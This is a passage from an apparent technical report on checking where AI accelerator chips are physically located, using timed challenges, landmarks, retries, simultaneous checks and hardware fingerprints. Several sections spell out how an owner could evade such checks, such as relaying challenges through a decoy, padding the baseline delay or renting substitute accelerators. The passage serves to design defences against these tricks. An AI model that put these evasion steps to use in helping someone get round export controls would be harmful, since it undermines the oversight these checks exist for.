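When the helper was as fast as the computer under test, the relay added about 1.6 milliseconds. The distance was negligible, so nearly all of this must be forwarding overhead, which a cheater with better equipment could reduce. When the computer under test was a slower laptop, the relayed answer arrived 17 milliseconds *sooner* than an honest one, so the helper could have been 1,700 kilometres away without the answer arriving late. The clock worked properly in both cases, but even a precise clock can't expose a relay when a faster helper makes up for the delay.

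The researchers also tried using the TPM in each computer as the clock, but it worked less well than the server ten network links away. Every test took about 1.3 seconds, and the TPM's time steps were too coarse to show the 1.6-millisecond delay. TPMs of the same model also counted different numbers of steps for the same program, so each would need its own deadline.

### Making the relay pay many times

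The other way to make a relay easier to detect is to divide the check into rounds. In each round the verifier sends a fresh number, the accelerator computes an answer from it, and the verifier waits for that answer before sending the next number. If the verifier sent all the numbers at once, the decoy could forward them together and add only one round trip of delay.

Suppose the exchange has k rounds, and in each one the relay adds a delay r while a faster answering accelerator saves a time g. The relayed exchange then takes k × (r − g) longer than an honest one. Random delays partly cancel out because some rounds are slow and others fast. If these delays are independent, the spread of the total time grows only as the square root of k.

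To separate the two totals by z standard deviations, the verifier needs:

k × (r − g) = z × spread × √k

Here the spread is that of a single round. Solving for k gives:

k = (z × spread ÷ (r − g))²

For the Kaliningrad relay, r is 1 millisecond. With an equally fast accelerator (g = 0) and z = 4, a spread of 5 milliseconds requires (4 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 400 rounds. A spread of 0.05 milliseconds gives 0.04, so one round is more than enough. Reducing the spread by a factor of 100 reduces the calculated number of rounds by a factor of 10,000, so moving the clock can be far more effective than repeating the exchange.

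The number of rounds rises steeply as the time saved approaches the relay delay:

| Time saved per round | Spread of 5 ms | Spread of 0.5 ms | Spread of 0.05 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 ms | 1,600 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.9 ms | 40,000 | 400 | 4 |
| 1 ms or more | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If the honest and relayed averages are four standard deviations apart, a deadline halfway between them leaves only two standard deviations on each side. If the delays follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of honest checks would fail and 2.3% of relayed ones would pass, which may be too many for a large fleet. Leaving four standard deviations on each side requires z = 8, and so 1,600 rounds instead of 400. With a 24-millisecond challenge and an RTT of 5 milliseconds, those rounds would take about 46 seconds.

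*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) uses repetition to detect a cuckoo attack on public kiosks, such as cash machines. In this attack, the attacker replaces the kiosk with an impostor that forwards requests to the real one. The user inserts a smart card, which asks the kiosk's TPM for a series of signatures and checks the total time. The TPM's own counter supplies the start and end times, and its signature protects them.

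In their experiment, each series of 200 signatures took about 148.8 seconds. Most of the totals were close together, and from those the researchers calculated that a relay could add at most 0.82 milliseconds to the whole series without detection. To carry all the messages in that time, they calculated, an attacker would need a link of 14.8 gigabits per second. Distance is a tighter limit, because 0.82 milliseconds divided among 200 exchanges leaves 4.1 microseconds for each, enough for about 410 metres of fibre.

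Some honest totals fell outside that group, though. The totals formed clusters 4 milliseconds apart, which the researchers attribute to interruptions and scheduling by the operating system. The slowest total they list was 8 milliseconds later than the main group. A deadline that allowed for it would give each exchange 40 microseconds, or 4 kilometres of fibre. That is still a short distance, given that the chip takes three quarters of a second to sign.

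The attacker can't switch to a faster TPM because the key is still inside the original one, and the result depends on this. A TPM that could sign with the same key 1% faster would save about 7.4 milliseconds per signature, enough for a relay of up to about 740 kilometres.

Fink and colleagues timed the TPM and the smart cards separately, after stopping many of the computer's background services, and never ran the whole system. They did not measure a false-alarm rate, but took the clusters as evidence that false alarms were likely. Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022), in *SYNERGÍA*, consider the method impractical for real data centres, partly because it needs statistics for each kind of hardware and computers with few background services running.

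### When more rounds do not help

Rounds fail completely if the answering accelerator saves at least as much time per round as the relay adds. Each extra round then leaves the cheater no worse off, and usually further ahead. The saving is normally a percentage of the round's run time, so the designer can calculate the longest useful round:

longest useful round = relay delay ÷ fraction of run time saved

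For the Kaliningrad relay, which adds 1 millisecond per round, and an accelerator that is 10% faster, the break-even challenge length is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 milliseconds. Repeating a 24-millisecond memory challenge would not help, because the cheater would save 2.4 milliseconds per round and lose 1 to the relay.

Dividing a long computation into shorter rounds helps. If a 2.9-second challenge is split into 100 rounds, each lasts 29 milliseconds, and the cheater's faster accelerator still saves more time than relaying adds. If it is split into 1,000 rounds, each lasts 2.9 milliseconds, and the cheater saves 0.29 milliseconds per round but loses 1 millisecond to relaying. With a spread of 5 milliseconds and z = 4, the formula gives 794 rounds, so 1,000 would be enough. Waiting for 1,000 round trips of 5 milliseconds would add 5 seconds to the check.

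A cheater with eight accelerators might save up to seven eighths of each round's time by splitting the work among them. The longest useful round would then be about 1.1 milliseconds. The designer can't keep shortening the rounds, because each one must be hard enough to need a full accelerator.

Correlated delays are the other reason that rounds can fail. Suppose congestion slows every round of a check by the same amount, or a hot chip runs slowly throughout. This shared delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds, exactly as the relay delay does, so it never averages out. However many rounds there are, the verifier needs:

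r − g > z × spread of the shared delay

With r = 1 millisecond, g = 0 and z = 4, the shared delay must have a spread of less than 0.25 milliseconds. If the total spread is 5 milliseconds and even a small part of it is shared, 400 rounds could be insufficient, and so could 4 million. Running the rounds over several days would reduce the effect of temporary congestion, but not of a lasting change of route. When Kovah and colleagues moved two computers to different parts of their campus, the measured time rose once messages had to cross three routers, and it stayed higher.

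The verifier could also add round trips without adding much computation, by adapting VIPER's method of choosing a partial result at the last moment. After a large matrix calculation, it would ask a series of quick questions about the result, each depending on the previous answer. The decoy would have to either forward each question, adding a delay of r each time, or fetch the whole result. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns is 134 megabytes at 16-bit precision, and sending it over a 100-gigabit link takes about 11 milliseconds. Ten questions could therefore increase the Kaliningrad relay's delay from 1 millisecond to about 11.

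This would work only if every part of the result depended on the whole calculation, because a decoy could compute a single entry of a simple matrix product on its own. A cheater with a link of many terabits per second could also fetch the matrix in a fraction of a millisecond, if the accelerator could send it that fast.

### The parallel with stored files

Cloud storage raises a very similar problem. A customer may pay a provider to keep a file in one country, but the provider may keep it in another and fetch it on request. The time to read the file from disk corresponds to the accelerator's run time, and fetching the file from abroad corresponds to the relay.

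*Proofs of Data Residency* suggests first locating the server, then proving that the file is on its local drives. A chip check needs the same two steps.

GeoProof, another scheme for checking a file's location, puts a timer on the data centre's local network, which removes the internet's variation from the measurement. The paper also estimates how far away a cheater with a faster disk could keep the file. Suppose the deadline allows 10 milliseconds for reading a disk, but the cheater's disk needs only 4. In the 6 milliseconds saved, a signal could travel through fibre to a disk 600 kilometres away and back. Putting the timer on the local network doesn't remove this saving, or the saving from a faster accelerator.

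Maram, Bentov and colleagues (2021), in *GoAT*, avoid installing a timer at all. They use existing internet servers that give out signed timestamps, and place the task between two of them:

1. The storage provider asks a nearby time server for the time and receives a signed timestamp.
2. The signature determines which parts of the file the provider must read.
3. The provider reads them and computes a short value that commits it to what it has read.
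4. The provider sends that value to the same time server and receives a second signed timestamp, which covers the value.
5. Anyone can later check the signatures and the time between them.

The provider can't start early because it doesn't know the first signature in advance, and it can't finish late because the second timestamp covers its result. A chip check could work the same way, with the accelerator doing its computation between the two timestamps. A decoy could still request both timestamps and relay the computation, so the time between them would have to be short enough to expose the relay.

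Some of these servers give the time only to the nearest second. The researchers work around this by chaining together enough tasks and requests to fill a whole second. If 20 tasks must fit into one second, each has 50 milliseconds on average, even though the clock can't measure an interval that short.

The timed task is also short. Computing a full proof that the provider has the file took about 18 milliseconds, so the provider does that after the timed task. The commitment in step 3 took only 1 to 4 milliseconds, depending on the size of the file.

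Even so, the time limit leaves a lot of slack. *GoAT* (2021) assumes that a cheater's messages travel at 200 kilometres per millisecond and an honest provider's at a third of that speed. It also allows 5 milliseconds for starting the exchange, 3.5 for processing with the faster type of time server and 2 for the commitment. A provider right next to the server would therefore have 10.5 milliseconds, and the file could be up to 1,050 kilometres away. For a provider 300 kilometres from the server, that distance rises to 1,950 kilometres.

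That may be precise enough to show that copies of a file are on different continents, as the researchers wanted, but it is far too imprecise for Gdansk. Their way of handling congestion could still be useful. An honest provider may retry until the network is quiet, so temporary congestion only makes the check take longer, but retrying cannot remove a relay's minimum delay.

File storage is also the easier problem in one respect, because a provider who puts a second copy of the file in the right country has given the customer what they paid for. The owner of a missing accelerator can't account for it by putting another of the same class in the right place.

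### Choosing where to put the clock

A designer can put the clock at a landmark, on the site's local network or inside the server. In the table, the spreads for the landmark and the local network are assumptions, and the landmark spread is the one used in the examples above. The in-server spread comes from VIPER.

| Clock | Spread of the connection | Same spread as distance in fibre | Equipment needed | Who could tamper with it |
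|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 5 ms | 500 km | One server for many sites | Its host, or someone who breaks into it |
| On-site | 0.05 ms | 5 km | At least one sealed device per site | The site's owner or staff |
| In-server | 4 ns | 0.4 m | One device per server, or a new server design | The owner, who can open the server |

A landmark, a machine whose position the verifier knows, is the cheapest option to run and the hardest for the chip's owner to reach. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes the standard way to use landmarks: the verifier learns from them how delay relates to distance, then uses that relation to locate the target. These measurements help the verifier choose a landmark with a steady connection, but the deadline still has to assume that the relay link is faster than an ordinary route.

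An on-site clock is more precise, but the owner could move it. If the owner moved the clock and the accelerators to Kaliningrad together, every challenge would still look normal. The verifier therefore also has to locate the clock, for example by pinging it from a landmark. At the speed of light in fibre, a ping of 0.6 milliseconds would put the clock within 60 kilometres of the landmark. If the challenge left 0.1 milliseconds of slack, an equally fast accelerator would be within 10 kilometres of the clock, and so within 70 kilometres of the landmark.

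The ping shows the clock's location only if the key has stayed inside the clock. The same assumption failed for the chip, but it may be easier to uphold for the clock. A site with 1,000 accelerators might need only one clock, so the verifier could afford a strong enclosure, tamper-evident seals and regular visits.

Ozga and colleagues use on-site clocks of this kind, which they call trusted beacons. A protected program on each server measures its round-trip time to a beacon in the same data centre to show that the server is there. They assume that nobody can move the beacons out of the building and that attackers have no physical access to the hardware. These assumptions are reasonable for a hospital or bank guarding its own data centre against outsiders, but not for a check on the data centre's owner.

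In 2018, ProximiTEE went further by attaching a trusted device directly to the machine being checked. AI servers would need one device each, so a site with 1,000 accelerators in servers of eight would need 125. The owner could unplug a device and connect it to a decoy, but the decoy would still have to relay the challenge, and the device would measure the delay.

The accelerator's own clock is not a safe alternative, because a decoy with the chip's key could sign any start and end times. The TPM in the kiosk scheme does sign its own times, but that works because its key is secret.

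A clock inside the server would be more precise than most of the challenges considered here require. If a 24-millisecond challenge has a run-time spread of 0.24 milliseconds, moving the clock from the local network into the server reduces the total spread only from 0.245 milliseconds to 0.24. For a 1.1-millisecond challenge with a run-time spread of 1%, the move would reduce the total from 0.051 milliseconds to 0.011, equivalent to going from about 5 kilometres of fibre to 1. That reduction could help in detecting a substitute accelerator on the other side of Gdansk, though it would make little difference for a relay from Kaliningrad, 100 kilometres away.

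## Setting the deadline when honest networks vary

Many verifiers will have no trusted clock inside the data centre, so they will have to time answers across the internet. Some honest answers will then arrive late for reasons unrelated to a relay. To set a deadline, the designer needs to know how late honest answers can be, how often they are late, and whether the cause lasts moments or weeks.

### Why honest answers arrive late

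Queueing is probably the most common cause of varying delays. When a link is busy, messages wait in routers until there is room. *Arcturus* (2025), a study of faster routes between cloud data centres, reports that delays from Singapore to Washington over Google's cloud occasionally reached 0.5 seconds. The minimum delay in fibre over that distance is about 155 milliseconds, so most of the 0.5 seconds was not due to distance.

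Public tables rarely show such extremes. Microsoft publishes medians, which half of all replies exceed. Verizon's recent monthly averages between London and New York range from 70.3 to 70.5 milliseconds, but single replies can vary widely even when the monthly average is that steady. *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (2026) recommends looking at the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 replies in 100 arrive. At one remote Norwegian site on a mobile network, delays were around 660 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of the mean. A data centre on fibre should do far better, but the designer will have to measure the high percentiles at each site.

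Baselines differ even over short distances. *BtrLog* (2026) reports median network delays of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.54 milliseconds from one client to three servers in different data centres of the same Amazon cloud region. The difference between the fastest and slowest is as much delay as 27 kilometres of fibre would add, so a landmark that moves to another data centre needs a new baseline.

Lost messages cause longer delays. De Kock (2025) found that 0.5 to 1% of messages between measuring devices in Germany and Sweden went missing. The sender resends a message only after waiting for an acknowledgement that doesn't come. Internet standards recommend waiting at least a second before resending, while Linux by default waits at least 200 milliseconds. Either wait is at least as long as the delay from a relay to the opposite side of the Earth.

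A firewall is more likely to block a check than to slow it down. IAPS notes that firewalls typically block pings from outside, so owners would have to configure their networks to let the verifier's pings through. The verifier should record missing answers separately from late ones, but it can't count them as passes, because a cheater could then pass by blocking every check.

The machines at the site also add delay. *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (2025) measured how fast rented Amazon servers processed a stream of records. The standard deviation of throughput was about 3 to 4% of the average, but the slowest run was 42% below the median for its type of server. Other work running on the accelerator can matter even more. It added 2.4 seconds to one H100 challenge, so the chip should be idle before timing starts.

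Cable faults have the most lasting effects. After two cables under the Baltic Sea were damaged in November 2024, Aben found that 20 to 30% of the measured paths had slowed. De Kock found that 70% of paths between Germany and Sweden had no added delay, while 20% slowed by more than 5 milliseconds. *How the Internet Routed Around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Stergiopoulos, 2025) also describes a landslide off Côte d'Ivoire that damaged several undersea cables in March 2024. Messages between Britain and South Africa then took about 20 to 30 milliseconds longer, which is close to the delay a relay from Shenzhen would add to an answer from Singapore.

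### Two deadlines compared

A tighter deadline misses fewer relays but raises more false alarms. To see how much, suppose that each honest answer arrives later than the chip's fastest possible answer by a random amount, from the network and the run time together. Suppose also that this lateness follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 millisecond, so most answers are slightly late and a few are very late. If the deadline is D milliseconds after the fastest possible answer, and a relay adds r milliseconds, the error rates are:

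false alarms = e^(−D)

missed relays = 1 − e^(−(D − r)), or zero if r is at least D

The second formula assumes that the answering accelerator is as fast as the registered chip. The slack is then equal to D.

| | Deadline of 3 ms | Deadline of 7 ms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| Missed relays that add 1 ms (Kaliningrad to Gdansk) | 86% | 99.8% |
| Missed relays that add 5 ms (500 km of fibre) | 0% | 86% |
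| Missed relays that add 26 ms (Shenzhen to Singapore) | 0% | 0% |

For a site in Singapore that only has to rule out a relay from Shenzhen, the 7-millisecond deadline is better because it exposes the relay and raises few false alarms. To expose a relay over 500 kilometres, the verifier needs the tighter deadline, which 5% of honest answers will fail. Neither deadline is much use against a relay from Kaliningrad. A 1-millisecond deadline would expose every such relay, but it would also reject 37% of honest answers.

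These results get worse if the accelerator that answers is faster. A 10% speedup would save 2.4 milliseconds on the 24-millisecond memory challenge, so the relay that adds 5 milliseconds would delay the answer by only 2.6 milliseconds overall. About a third of the relayed answers would then meet the 3-millisecond deadline.

The exponential distribution also leaves out lost messages. If 0.5% of exchanges lose a message, both false-alarm rates rise by about half a percentage point. As with rare slow runs, retrying is better than extending the deadline.

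### Taking the fastest of several answers

In *BFT-PoLoc*, each landmark sends 20 messages and keeps only the shortest RTT. IAPS suggests the same number for chips. Queues grow and shrink, so at least one of the 20 messages will probably meet little traffic. If the delays in the example are independent, the fastest of 20 answers is late by 0.05 milliseconds on average, compared with 1 millisecond for a single answer.

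A long route delays all 20 answers equally, so even the fastest one includes that delay. The same is true of a relay. With a deadline of 0.5 milliseconds for the fastest of 20 answers, an honest chip would fail about once in 22,000 checks, and every relay that added 1 millisecond would fail.

Running 20 performance challenges may take far more computing than sending 20 pings, which takes almost none. Repeating the 2.9-second challenge 20 times would take 58 seconds of computing. In a large training run, where many chips work in step, pausing one chip might hold up the others too. Short challenges have another advantage here, since repeating the 24-millisecond challenge 20 times would take only about half a second.

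The verifier can avoid most of this work by stopping at the first answer that meets the deadline. This gives the same verdict as running every attempt and judging the fastest. With a 3-millisecond deadline and up to three attempts, an honest chip fails all three about 0.012% of the time and needs 1.05 attempts on average. A single attempt with a 7-millisecond deadline raises more than seven times as many false alarms as that and misses most relays that add 5 milliseconds.

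Retries can even make the Kaliningrad relay detectable. With a deadline of 0.9 milliseconds and up to eight attempts, every relay that adds 1 millisecond fails, while honest chips fail 0.07% of checks and need 1.7 attempts on average. But a cheater also gets eight attempts, so the designer has to calculate the slack from the fastest run the best available accelerator might achieve, not its average run.

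### Finding the normal time for an honest site

All these deadlines start from the fastest honest answer time, which the verifier has to know. The verifier could avoid measuring it by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and rejecting any chip that replies too slowly to rule out a forbidden country. In its 2024 report, IAPS estimated that honest chips would fail such a strict test quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This estimate is rough because it rests on what IAPS calls a moderate amount of experimentation with real ping times.

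South Korea shows why the rate could be so high. Seoul is about 38 kilometres from the North Korean border, so a landmark there could rule out a signer across the border only if the reply came within 0.25 milliseconds. To rule out China, about 390 kilometres away, the reply would have to come within 2.6 milliseconds. But the median round-trip time between Microsoft's cloud regions in Seoul and Busan was about 10 milliseconds in mid-2024. From a reply that slow, the verifier could conclude only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark over fibre, or 1,500 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Even the smaller circle around Seoul includes Beijing and Shanghai. An honest chip in Busan would therefore fail nearly every time unless the verifier put a landmark closer to it.

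The alternative is to calibrate the deadline by measuring how long honest replies take. In *BFT-PoLoc*, each landmark pings machines at known places, plots their distances against their RTTs, and draws a curve through the greatest distance seen at each RTT. When a new machine replies, the landmark calculates the machine's maximum distance from this curve rather than from the speed of a signal in a straight fibre.

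The researchers tested this on 450 machines in the United States, with another 450 acting as landmarks. They accepted a machine if the measurements placed it within 1,000 kilometres of its claimed location. About 67% of the honest machines passed when the calculation used the plain speed of light in fibre, and 95% passed with the calibrated curves. The pass rate with the calibrated curves fell to 85% with 37 landmarks and 80% with 22.

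They also tested false claims that 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba were in the United States. The 1,000-kilometre limit caught all of them. A looser limit of 1,500 kilometres cut the share of honest machines rejected from 5% to 2%, but caught only 90% of the false claims.

Client Presence Verification, which Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, in *CPV*, published in 2015, calibrates each region separately and works as follows:

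1. Three verifiers form a triangle around the claimed location.
2. They estimate the delays between one another and between each of them and the device.
3. They treat those delays as lengths and calculate areas. If the device is inside the triangle, the three smaller triangles that it forms with the verifiers should have about the same total area as the large one. If it is outside, their total should be larger.
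4. They repeat the measurement and accept the device if it passes often enough. Tests on machines at known places set the tolerance and the pass rate.

The method compares delays within one region, so congestion that slows them all by a similar proportion has little effect. It also uses the faster direction of each path where it can, because the two directions often differ. In one example, messages between two places about 950 kilometres apart took 30 milliseconds one way and 16 the other, a difference that halving the round-trip time would hide.

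Across 34 triangles in the United States and Canada, the method rejected 12.3% of honest devices and accepted 9% of false claims. Many of the errors involved honest devices near the edge of a triangle. Excluding those devices lowered the rates to 2% and 1.1%, and 10 to 20 repetitions were enough to reach roughly those levels. Abdou and colleagues chose the best settings for each triangle knowing where every device was, so error rates on new devices will probably be somewhat higher.

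Neither method exposes a decoy, but a performance challenge can still use calibration to predict the honest round-trip time (RTT) to the site, which is the starting point for setting the deadline. For the relay's delay, the designer should use the physical minimum rather than a curve based on ordinary routes.

### Guarding against a padded baseline

An owner who knows that the verifier is measuring a baseline can inflate it by delaying the chip's answers. Suppose a new chip in Gdansk delays every answer by 5 milliseconds during the first month. The verifier records the slower times as normal and sets the deadline 5 milliseconds too late. The owner then removes the delay, moves the chip to Kaliningrad and leaves a decoy in Gdansk to relay its answers. The relay adds about 1 millisecond, and the decoy can hold each answer for another 4 so that the total time doesn't change.

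A manufacturer can measure the run time before the sale, but the owner could still pad the network part of the baseline. A verifier could try to remove that part by pinging the site just before the challenge and subtracting the ping's RTT from the answer time. This would largely cancel out congestion between the verifier and the site, leaving the run time and any relay delay. But the decoy also answers the pings, so it could hide a relay that added 1 millisecond to the answer by delaying its ping replies by 1 millisecond.

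Several precautions make padding harder:

- **Measure from equipment the owner doesn't control.** The internet provider's router next to the site, or other customers on the same network, should have nearly the same RTT as an honest chip.
- **Limit the baseline.** If a site's RTT is much longer than the calibrated curve predicts, the verifier can add a closer landmark instead of accepting a later deadline.
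- **Let the baseline fall but not rise.** Any faster honest answer should shorten the deadline at once, while a slower pattern should lengthen it only after the owner has explained the cause.
- **Check it in person.** An inspector can connect a trusted computer at the site and measure the RTT to it without relying on the owner's equipment.

IAPS suggests a hard limit on delay for ordinary location pings. A reply slower than the limit does not rule out a restricted location, whatever caused the delay. This removes the benefit of padding, but it brings back the false alarms of a strict test unless landmarks are close to the sites.

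### False alarms across a large fleet

If a verifier checks 100,000 chips every day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If 20 chips have been moved behind decoys and the check catches all of them, the verifier would have to investigate 120 chips to find those 20.

If failures are independent, retesting removes nearly all the false alarms. The chance of an honest chip failing two checks is 0.1% of 0.1%, which in this fleet means one false alarm every ten days. Requiring three failures would reduce that to one in about 27 years.

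A relay that always misses the deadline will miss it again on a retest, but retesting helps a relay that sometimes meets it. With the 7-millisecond deadline, an answer relayed over 500 kilometres of fibre is late 13.5% of the time, and two in a row are late only 1.8% of the time. The verifier should therefore count late answers even when the retest is on time. With the 3-millisecond deadline and one timed attempt a day, an honest chip would be late about 5 times in 100 days, and one answering through Kaliningrad about 13 or 14 times. Over a few months, this count could expose a relay that most single checks would not catch.

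### When lateness lasts

Retesting removes few false alarms if their cause persists until the next test. If lasting route changes caused 20 of the 100 daily false alarms, about 20 would remain no matter how many times the verifier repeated the check that day.

Lasting causes of delay also affect many chips at once. Suppose a cable fault adds 5 milliseconds of delay on the route to an honest site with 1,000 chips. With a 3-millisecond deadline, every chip there would fail every check until the route recovered or the verifier changed the baseline.

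IAPS proposes comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, but that period may be too short. *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Strachan, 2025) lists cable outages between November 2024 and February 2025. Two lasted 10 days, one 12 days and one 33 days. Traffic may return to a fast route before the cable is repaired, but a verifier can't count on that.

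Extending the deadline during the fault would stop the alarms but would also give every relay another 5 milliseconds. A cheater who learns of a fault from the news could start relaying then and plausibly blame the fault for the late answers. It is safer to keep the deadline and time the site from a landmark whose route avoids the damaged cable.

### Deadlines on payment cards

Contactless payment cards are a useful comparison because payment companies already use timing limits to detect relays. *Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world* (2012) describes a relay attack on Google Wallet, a phone app used in place of a card. Reading the phone's security chip directly took about 30 milliseconds. When the attackers relayed the messages over a mobile network, more than half of the replies took over a second.

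The contactless standard at the time set a limit of 500 milliseconds for the whole transaction. Most of these relays took longer, but terminals did not have to stop a transaction that exceeded the limit. The limit was also generous compared with the 30 milliseconds that a direct reply took, so a faster relay might have met it.

Mastercard's newer protocol times a separate short exchange instead of the whole payment. It can detect relays that add about 5 milliseconds, while relays built from smartphones add about 30. Timing a card is much easier than timing an accelerator over the internet, because the card is a few centimetres from the clock and does little work during the exchange.

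Even there, the choice of what to time matters. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Practical EMV relay protection* that Mastercard's limits would be more reliable if the terminal timed the basic radio exchange beneath the payment messages. The equivalent for an accelerator might be to time a short program running directly on the chip instead of a request that passes through several layers of host software. Radu and colleagues also used phones with the manufacturer's software restrictions removed to get around a countermeasure that Visa had proposed.

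Their own protocol, L1RP, moves the timing to the radio exchange. According to the project's page, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, Mastercard and the card-standards body EMVCo have accepted L1RP, and work is under way to add it to the international standard for contactless cards.

In *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues describe existing timing checks as "trivially broken in the presence of rogue readers", because a dishonest terminal can ignore the time limit. Better timing cannot fix this weakness, and a check on an AI chip would share it if the chip's owner controlled the clock.

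### What to do after a late answer

A late answer is a reason to look further, and the cheapest steps should come first:

1. **Retest.** The verifier sends a fresh challenge at once, which deals with most queues and lost messages. If that fails, it tries again at a quieter time of day, after confirming that the chip is idle.
2. **Change the landmark.** A relay adds the same delay whichever landmark sends the challenge, while a damaged cable slows only the landmarks whose routes use it. If answers are late from one landmark and normal from three others, the route is the likely cause. If they are equally late from all four, the cause is at or near the site, and pings to neighbouring equipment can show whether the local network is slow.
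3. **Ask for an explanation.** The owner may be able to point to maintenance, a new internet provider or a cooling fault, and the provider can confirm changes to the network. Traceroute can help but may miss a change of cable. Of the 2,141 paths between Germany and Finland in the Baltic study, Stergiopoulos counted 460 that switched to another circuit, which can happen without any change in the routers that traceroute lists. Another 1,044 changed route within a single network.
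4. **Inspect.** If the delay continues and the explanation doesn't account for it, someone has to visit. The inspector should compare the chip's serial number with the register and run the challenge on the chip while it is disconnected from outside networks. If the chip passes, the inspector can measure a new baseline before leaving.

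## Adding checks for relays that timing cannot show

A relayed answer can still arrive on time. If the decoy in Gdansk relays the check to a substitute accelerator 5 kilometres away by fibre, the relay adds only 0.05 milliseconds. Honest answers may vary by that much even when the clock is on the site's local network.

Such accelerators aren't hard to find, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. Tee and Happel rented the H200s for their tests from one provider, vast.ai.

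An accepted answer seems to prove three claims, but only the one about the key is certain to be true. The verifier needs evidence other than timing to learn whether the registered accelerator is at the site.

### Challenging many chips at once

One substitute accelerator can answer for many missing chips if the verifier challenges them one at a time. Suppose a site has 1,000 decoys, and each receives one 1-second challenge a day at a separate time. The substitute can answer them all in a total of about 17 minutes and do other work for the rest of the day.

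If the verifier sends all 1,000 challenges at the same moment, the answers are all due about a second later. Ignoring the small relay delay, the number that one accelerator can answer in time is:

answers per accelerator = (normal run time + allowance for late answers) ÷ cheater's run time, rounded down

With an allowance of 0.05 seconds, an equally fast accelerator can answer one challenge, so the cheater needs 1,000 accelerators. Accelerators twice as fast could answer two challenges each, so 500 would be enough.

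Very short challenges weaken a simultaneous check. If the run time is 1.1 milliseconds and the allowance is 5 milliseconds, one accelerator can answer five challenges in a row, and 200 accelerators can answer for 1,000 decoys. A distance check works best with a short computation, but a simultaneous check needs one that is long compared with the allowance, so the verifier may have to run both kinds of challenge. The longer one must also keep the whole chip busy, or one accelerator could work on several at once.

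A simultaneous check counts accelerators without identifying them. If a site has 900 genuine chips and 100 decoys, and the verifier challenges 500 devices at random, about 50 of those will be decoys, and about 450 unchallenged genuine chips will be free to answer for them. A shortage appears only when the challenges outnumber the genuine chips, so the verifier has to challenge more than 900 devices at once.

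The owner might also borrow accelerators from another site. With 5 milliseconds of slack, any accelerator within 500 kilometres by fibre could help, so the verifier would have to challenge every registered accelerator of that class within that range at the same moment. Cutting the slack to 0.1 milliseconds would reduce the range to 10 kilometres. The owner could still use unregistered accelerators, such as those sold before the register began.

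The check should come at an unpredictable time. Suppose an accelerator rents for $3 an hour and the cheater needs 1,000 of them to pass. If the cheater knows when the check will happen, renting them for an hour costs $3,000. If the check could happen at any time, the cheater has to rent them all day, which costs $72,000 a day. That is about $26,000 a year for each missing chip, which may be close to the price of the chip itself.

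For honest owners, the lost computing time is small. One second a day is about 0.001% of a chip's time, although stopping and restarting its normal work may take longer than the challenge. The timing matters more, and its effect depends on what the site does:

- **Training a large model.** If pausing one chip holds up the rest, a thousand separate checks could stop the whole run for 17 minutes a day, while one simultaneous check would stop it for a second.
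- **Answering customers' requests.** Separate checks would be barely noticeable because other chips could take over. A simultaneous check would interrupt the entire service.

A few seconds' notice would let the owner pause the work in an orderly way, but would probably be too short for a cheater to rent 1,000 accelerators. The site's power supply would also have to handle every chip going from idle to full load at once. For 1,000 H100s, at a nominal 700 watts each, the load could rise by nearly 0.7 megawatts.

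### Identifying the chip that answers

A hardware fingerprint checks for a substitute chip more directly. Alpay and Alpay designed theirs for customers who rent a GPU and want to know whether the provider has swapped it for another.

The program runs on each of the GPU's processing units in turn, while the others wait. The unit makes a chain of memory reads, each depending on the one before, and counts the clock cycles they take. Some units have a longer path to a given part of memory than others. Repeating the measurement for every unit and several parts of memory produces a table of delays, called a latency map.

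Alpay and Alpay measured five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They ran the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and recorded a map about once a minute. The delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average, so the map seems stable enough to identify the GPU.

The evidence that it can tell chips apart is weaker. Alpay and Alpay tested only two chips, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. Their method assigned every measurement to the right chip, but these are different products with 170 and 188 processing units, so a verifier could have distinguished them by counting those units. For two chips of the same model, the case that matters for detecting a substitute, they rely on earlier research. Tee and Happel's seeded fingerprint distinguished 24 chips of one model, with 98.8% accuracy from a single run and 100% from the better of two.

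The latency map also helps confirm the accelerator's class. On the V100, memory behaved as a single region. On the H200, it was divided in two, and reading across the divide took 31 cycles longer. The B200's processing units split into two groups of 74, one on each die. The 2.5-second measurement comes from this test of the B200's class, so an identity check might take more or less time.

To locate the machines, Alpay and Alpay used network delays, and the precision depended heavily on how close the landmarks were:

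| Measurement | Landmarks that responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Run with distant landmarks | 30 | Tightest single limit 3,168 km |

They also checked whether the delays ruled out false locations, which they call "decoys". These are places on a map, whereas this check has to detect devices with extracted keys. The delays measured for the B200 ruled out all 11 decoys. In the run with distant landmarks, where the claimed site was Sofia, the delays ruled out nine but left Reykjavik possible.

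Alpay and Alpay claim that the fingerprint closes the relay gap, and they have in mind a chip in a forbidden place that forwards its challenge to a different chip in a permitted one. But the decoy in Gdansk can forward the challenge in the opposite direction, to the registered chip in Kaliningrad, and return the right fingerprint.

Only the deadline can then expose the relay, as with Tee and Happel's fingerprint. If a 2.5-second measurement varied by 1%, or 25 milliseconds, that variation would hide a relay over 2,500 kilometres of fibre. The fingerprint would have to be much faster, or the verifier would need another way to stop the decoy from reaching the chip.

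### Watching or cutting the site's outside links

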